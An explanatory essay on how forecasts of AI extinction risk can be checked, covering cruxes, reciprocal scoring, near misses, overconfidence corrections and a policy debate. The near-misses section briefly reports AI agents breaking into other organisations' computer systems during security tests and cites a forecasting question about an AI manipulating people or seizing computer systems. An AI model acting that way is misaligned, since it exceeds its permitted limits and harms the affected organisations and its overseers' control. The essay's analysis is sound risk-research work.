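| Most informative of ten popular questions from forecasting websites | 0.28% |

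Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. That figure is very rough because there were only eight raters and some of their forecasts were snap judgments. The top question also shows a problem with the approach. Forecasters would learn a great deal about the risk of extinction from large-scale deaths with no effective response, but by then a catastrophe would have started.

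The main objection to cruxes is that they don't test the most important step, which is deciding how much a warning sign should change a forecast. By 2030, forecasters will learn whether they gave sensible probabilities to the warning signs, but no outcome will show whether someone who moved from 25% to 6.2% should have moved to 15% instead. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking whether people change their estimates as they said they would, but that only tests consistency, and people can consistently change their estimates by the wrong amount.

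Checking the cruxes early can also bias the results. Suppose perfectly calibrated forecasters give each of 100 possible events a 10% chance of happening by 2030. Three years before the deadline, four events have happened and 96 questions are still open. A researcher who scores only the settled questions will find that events given a 10% chance happened every time. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows that this can make accurate forecasts of rare events look much too low, and that researchers must filter their data before judging calibration. One way is to count only questions whose deadlines have passed.

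The public can now forecast some of these questions on the website Metaculus. Its *Conditional Trees* (2024), which closes in 2100, includes the extinction question, four of the most informative indicators, and questions that combine extinction with each indicator.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Another approach is to score forecasters against each other's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting forecasters with strong records into two teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median. The 2022 tournament used this method for questions about extinction.

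In one example, three people must predict how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three agree. They could all win by saying zero, without doing any research. But if one of them is known to research every question carefully, the others do best by researching it too, provided they expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer.

Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model. A forecaster cares about being close to the truth, with weight t, and about being close to the others' average, with weight m, which depends on the prize. If she loses the squared distance in each case, her best forecast is

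(t × her own estimate + m × her estimate of the others' average) / (t + m).

In the model, everyone's information is unbiased, so a forecaster's best guess about what the others will say is the same as her best guess about the truth, and she should report it. But suppose she thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 2% and expects the others to say 10%. If the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth, her best forecast is 8%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. But those records come from questions with known answers, and may not show who is biased about AI catastrophes.

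An error that everyone shares and nobody suspects is worse, because honest estimates then agree and everyone scores well. Larger prizes make forecasters work harder and agree more closely on the wrong answer.

The method did well in an experiment on ten questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,284 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. Participants forecast figures for 30 June, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, giving a median and four other values to show their uncertainty. In two groups, the five best forecasters won $100 each. One of these groups was judged by the outcomes and the other by how close its members' forecasts came to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third group, prizes did not depend on accuracy.

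| | Error of median forecasts | Error of all five values |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy not rewarded | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Lower numbers are better, and zero is the average for the group with no reward for accuracy. People scored against superforecasters did about as well on the first measure as people scored against outcomes, and slightly worse on the second.

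Neither measure tests calibration. The second adds up the squared distances between the outcome and all five values, so a forecaster would do best by giving the same number five times, which claims no uncertainty. The experiment therefore shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to find good answers, but not that it teaches them how confident to be.

The questions were also ones that research helps answer. Someone who looks up last week's oil price gets closer to both the superforecasters' estimates and the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more work brings anyone closer to the true probability of extinction. They add that future forecasters could start from the medians published by the 2022 tournament, so their estimates would converge without any new evidence.

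The scores would also depend heavily on the choice of panel. In the 2023 project, a forecaster would have scored best by saying about 0.12% if she were scored against the sceptics, and about 20% if she were scored against the concerned group. Both groups had studied the subject for weeks and understood each other's arguments. A forecaster who learned from these scores would get better at predicting the views of whichever group she was scored against.

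Reciprocal scoring is easier to defend when the alternative is no accountability. Karger and colleagues used it with two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters to estimate how government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Nobody can observe these effects directly, because nobody can see how many people would have died in the same country under a different policy. The scoring at least gave the forecasters a reason to do the work and to avoid numbers that a careful colleague would find absurd.

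### Near misses and small incidents

Small accidents are much more common than disasters, so they could provide feedback sooner. This works for asteroids, as Narayanan and Kapoor explain. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They can therefore estimate how often an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe occurs, though nobody has observed one. Narayanan and Kapoor think the method works only because an asteroid impact is a purely physical event.

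A similar method has had some success with AI behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict how often a language model will do something undesirable after its release, when it will receive far more queries than in testing. Even if the behaviour never occurs in testing, researchers can calculate the probability that each query would produce it, then extrapolate from the queries with the highest probabilities. In one set of tests, a method designed for such extremes had an average error of about 0.8 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for a simpler statistical method.

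These forecasts use near misses as measurements rather than anecdotes. They depend on queries after release being similar to those in the test, and on the model staying the same. A more capable model might behave differently. Besides the model's behaviour, whether a catastrophe follows also depends on what people let the model do and how they respond when it goes wrong.

Real incidents are harder to interpret. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. A worried observer may conclude that AI agents will exceed the limits people set for them, while a sceptic may conclude that people notice such incidents and stop them before they become disasters.

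Both conclusions can be reasonable, because the risk depends on how often incidents occur and how often they get out of control. A contained incident is a reason to think that incidents are more common than one had thought, but less likely to get out of control. But it takes many contained incidents to show that they rarely get out of control. If a quarter of all incidents did, there would be about a 6% chance that ten in a row were contained. Ten contained incidents would also be unsurprising if only one in a million got out of control.

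Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people can take near misses as reassurance. This is a mistake when luck prevented the disaster, because the next incident may go differently. It is more reasonable when a safeguard worked as its designers intended, and investigators may be able to tell which happened. Near misses can also change the risk. If companies improve their security after an incident and no disaster follows, the improvements may have prevented one.

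People would find it harder to fit an incident to their existing views if they had said beforehand what it would mean. The conditional-trees questions do this for several kinds of warning. The one about power-seeking is whether developers will have to spend over $5 million trying to disable or destroy an AI after it has done something like manipulate people or take over important computer systems.

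Writing down the probabilities in advance can also expose inconsistencies. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, imagines someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. This person thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and says such an attack would raise his estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to one in 100,000, ten times his overall estimate. Hickman calls the increase tenfold, so the one in a thousand may be a slip, but a real forecaster could make the same mistake without noticing.

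Nuclear weapons are an example of how little even serious near misses can help forecasters. A country has used nuclear weapons in only one war, and several close calls have followed. Hickman cites James Acton, who compared forecasting nuclear use today with forecasting an American presidential election using only results from before the electoral system changed in 1804. Acton still thinks forecasting is worth trying, partly because it makes people consider which events would raise the risk.

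### A general correction for overconfidence

If people are usually overconfident, an analyst could adjust their estimates of AI risk to correct for this. The log-odds model from the experiments on calibration training provides a formula. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, the formula takes the square root of the odds, which changes an estimate of 90% to 75%.

Correcting for overconfidence by taking the square root of the odds would raise both groups' estimates. The sceptics' 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012. The square root is 0.0347, or a probability of 3.35%, which is 28 times their original estimate. The concerned group's 20% is odds of 0.25. The square root is 0.5, or a probability of 33%.

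This happens because the formula moves every probability towards 50%. That makes sense for a quiz with two possible answers, where someone who knows nothing should say 50%. It makes much less sense for extinction, because few people would say someone who knows nothing about AI should give it a 50% chance of wiping out humanity.

An analyst could instead move the estimates towards a base rate by choosing a different β. If the base rate is 1% and α is still 0.5, the sceptics' 0.12% becomes 0.35% and the concerned group's 20% becomes 4.8%. If the base rate is one in a million, the concerned group's 20% becomes 0.05%. The result then depends mostly on the base rate, which the two sides can't agree on.

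We also have no good way to choose α. The table shows the results with values from two groups whose forecasts researchers have checked. For the national security officials in Friedman's survey, α and β come from how often statements proved true when the officials had given them a 10% or 90% chance. For the Canadian intelligence analysts, α comes from Mandel and Barnes's correction for the analysts' underconfidence, which changed 75% to 90%.

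| Source of the correction | α | β | 0.12% becomes | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 0.5 | 0 | 3.35% | 33% |
| National security officials | 0.24 | −0.24 | 14% | 36% |
| Canadian analysts | 2 | 0 | 0.00014% | 5.9% |

The last two rows differ by a factor of about 100,000 for the sceptics, although both corrections are based on professionals' judgments of international affairs. Neither group's record shows how to correct an estimate as low as 0.12%. An analyst has to assume that a pattern found between roughly 10% and 90% continues far below 10%, and testing that assumption would take thousands of forecasts of similar events.

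Evidence about rare events gives some reason to lower small probabilities instead. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews findings that people tend to overestimate the chance of rare events and to avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. One reason is that someone who should say 0.1%, for example, can be too high by many percentage points but too low by only a tenth of a point. This tendency could justify an α above 1, but a group that has studied one risk for months may not share it.

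The same difficulty arises when the forecasters are language models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of them that estimates how confident to be in claims about an AI system's safety. Its designers first tested it on ordinary forecasting questions about events after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those from Metaculus and had a better calibration score. Such a test can reveal that a panel is wildly overconfident about everything, but it can't show that the degree of caution that suits ordinary news events also suits claims about AI safety.

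### Whether the probabilities are useful for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways: pointing to similar past events, deriving it from a reliable theory, or asking for trust in her own judgment. For AI extinction, they find no suitable past events and no theory like the one for asteroid impacts. That leaves personal judgment, and careful people's judgments differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

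They also argue that a good record can't show whose judgment to trust, because ordinary scores barely change when a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. In their thought experiment, the true probabilities of events are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Two forecasters know every probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that reliably showing which forecaster was better would take on the order of a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, and a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily.

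These figures overstate the difficulty because they average over all the forecasts, when only 1% of them are affected. A calibration curve would reveal the problem with far fewer forecasts. Events that the cautious forecaster put at exactly 1% would happen about 0.5% of the time, and researchers could notice this with roughly 3,000 such forecasts, or 300,000 forecasts in total. If the true risks were one in a million, 300 forecasts of 1% with no event would already look suspicious. Researchers can therefore detect exaggerated small risks if they have several hundred comparable cases. They have none for AI catastrophes, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds there.

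They suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They also point out that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to someone who says 0% and is wrong, which encourages unsure forecasters to choose the higher end of their range. They acknowledge in a note that the score rewards reporting the average of that range. But the average can be close to the high end on a logarithmic scale. For example, a forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or one in a million should report 5%.

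Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is partly about legitimacy. They argue that restrictions on releasing AI models would deprive people of benefits they could have had, and that those people are entitled to reasons they can examine. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, and they think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful to governments.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but ask why a government should act on those probabilities. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the Doom Debates podcast, nevertheless dismisses their essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning.

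Hickman, who works at Metaculus, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too when they call the risk possibly "negligible" and say that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Numbers would make these claims easier to examine and let readers track how opinion changes. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers and politicians gave conflicting verbal assessments. Russia invaded on 24 February.

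The Ukraine example supports tracking forecasts more than estimates of extinction. Troop movements gave forecasters new evidence every week, and they learned the answer within three months. Hickman also wants to track who keeps getting near-term AI developments wrong, but in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to beliefs about extinction.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. They place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom, which is a political principle and doesn't depend on how large the risk is. Someone who thinks the burden should fall on companies that expose others to danger could accept all of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about forecasting and still favour restrictions.

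Another reader noted that when people estimate AI risk, it is unclear what they assume others will do about it. For asteroids, one can estimate the risk if nobody intervenes, then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. For AI, there is no obvious level of risk without precautions, because companies already try to make their systems controllable to satisfy customers. Two people who put the risk at 5% and 10% may agree about the technology and differ only about how governments will respond. A government choosing a policy needs to know how much that policy would change the risk, which a single overall estimate doesn't show.

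How much the unreliability matters depends on the decision. If a cheap precaution is worth taking when the risk exceeds 0.1%, both groups' median estimates from 2023 justify it, though the sceptics' only just does. One participant in that project thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. But the two groups' estimates lead to opposite decisions about a measure that makes sense only if the risk exceeds 5%, such as a long and costly halt to AI development. None of the available feedback can show which estimate is closer to the truth.
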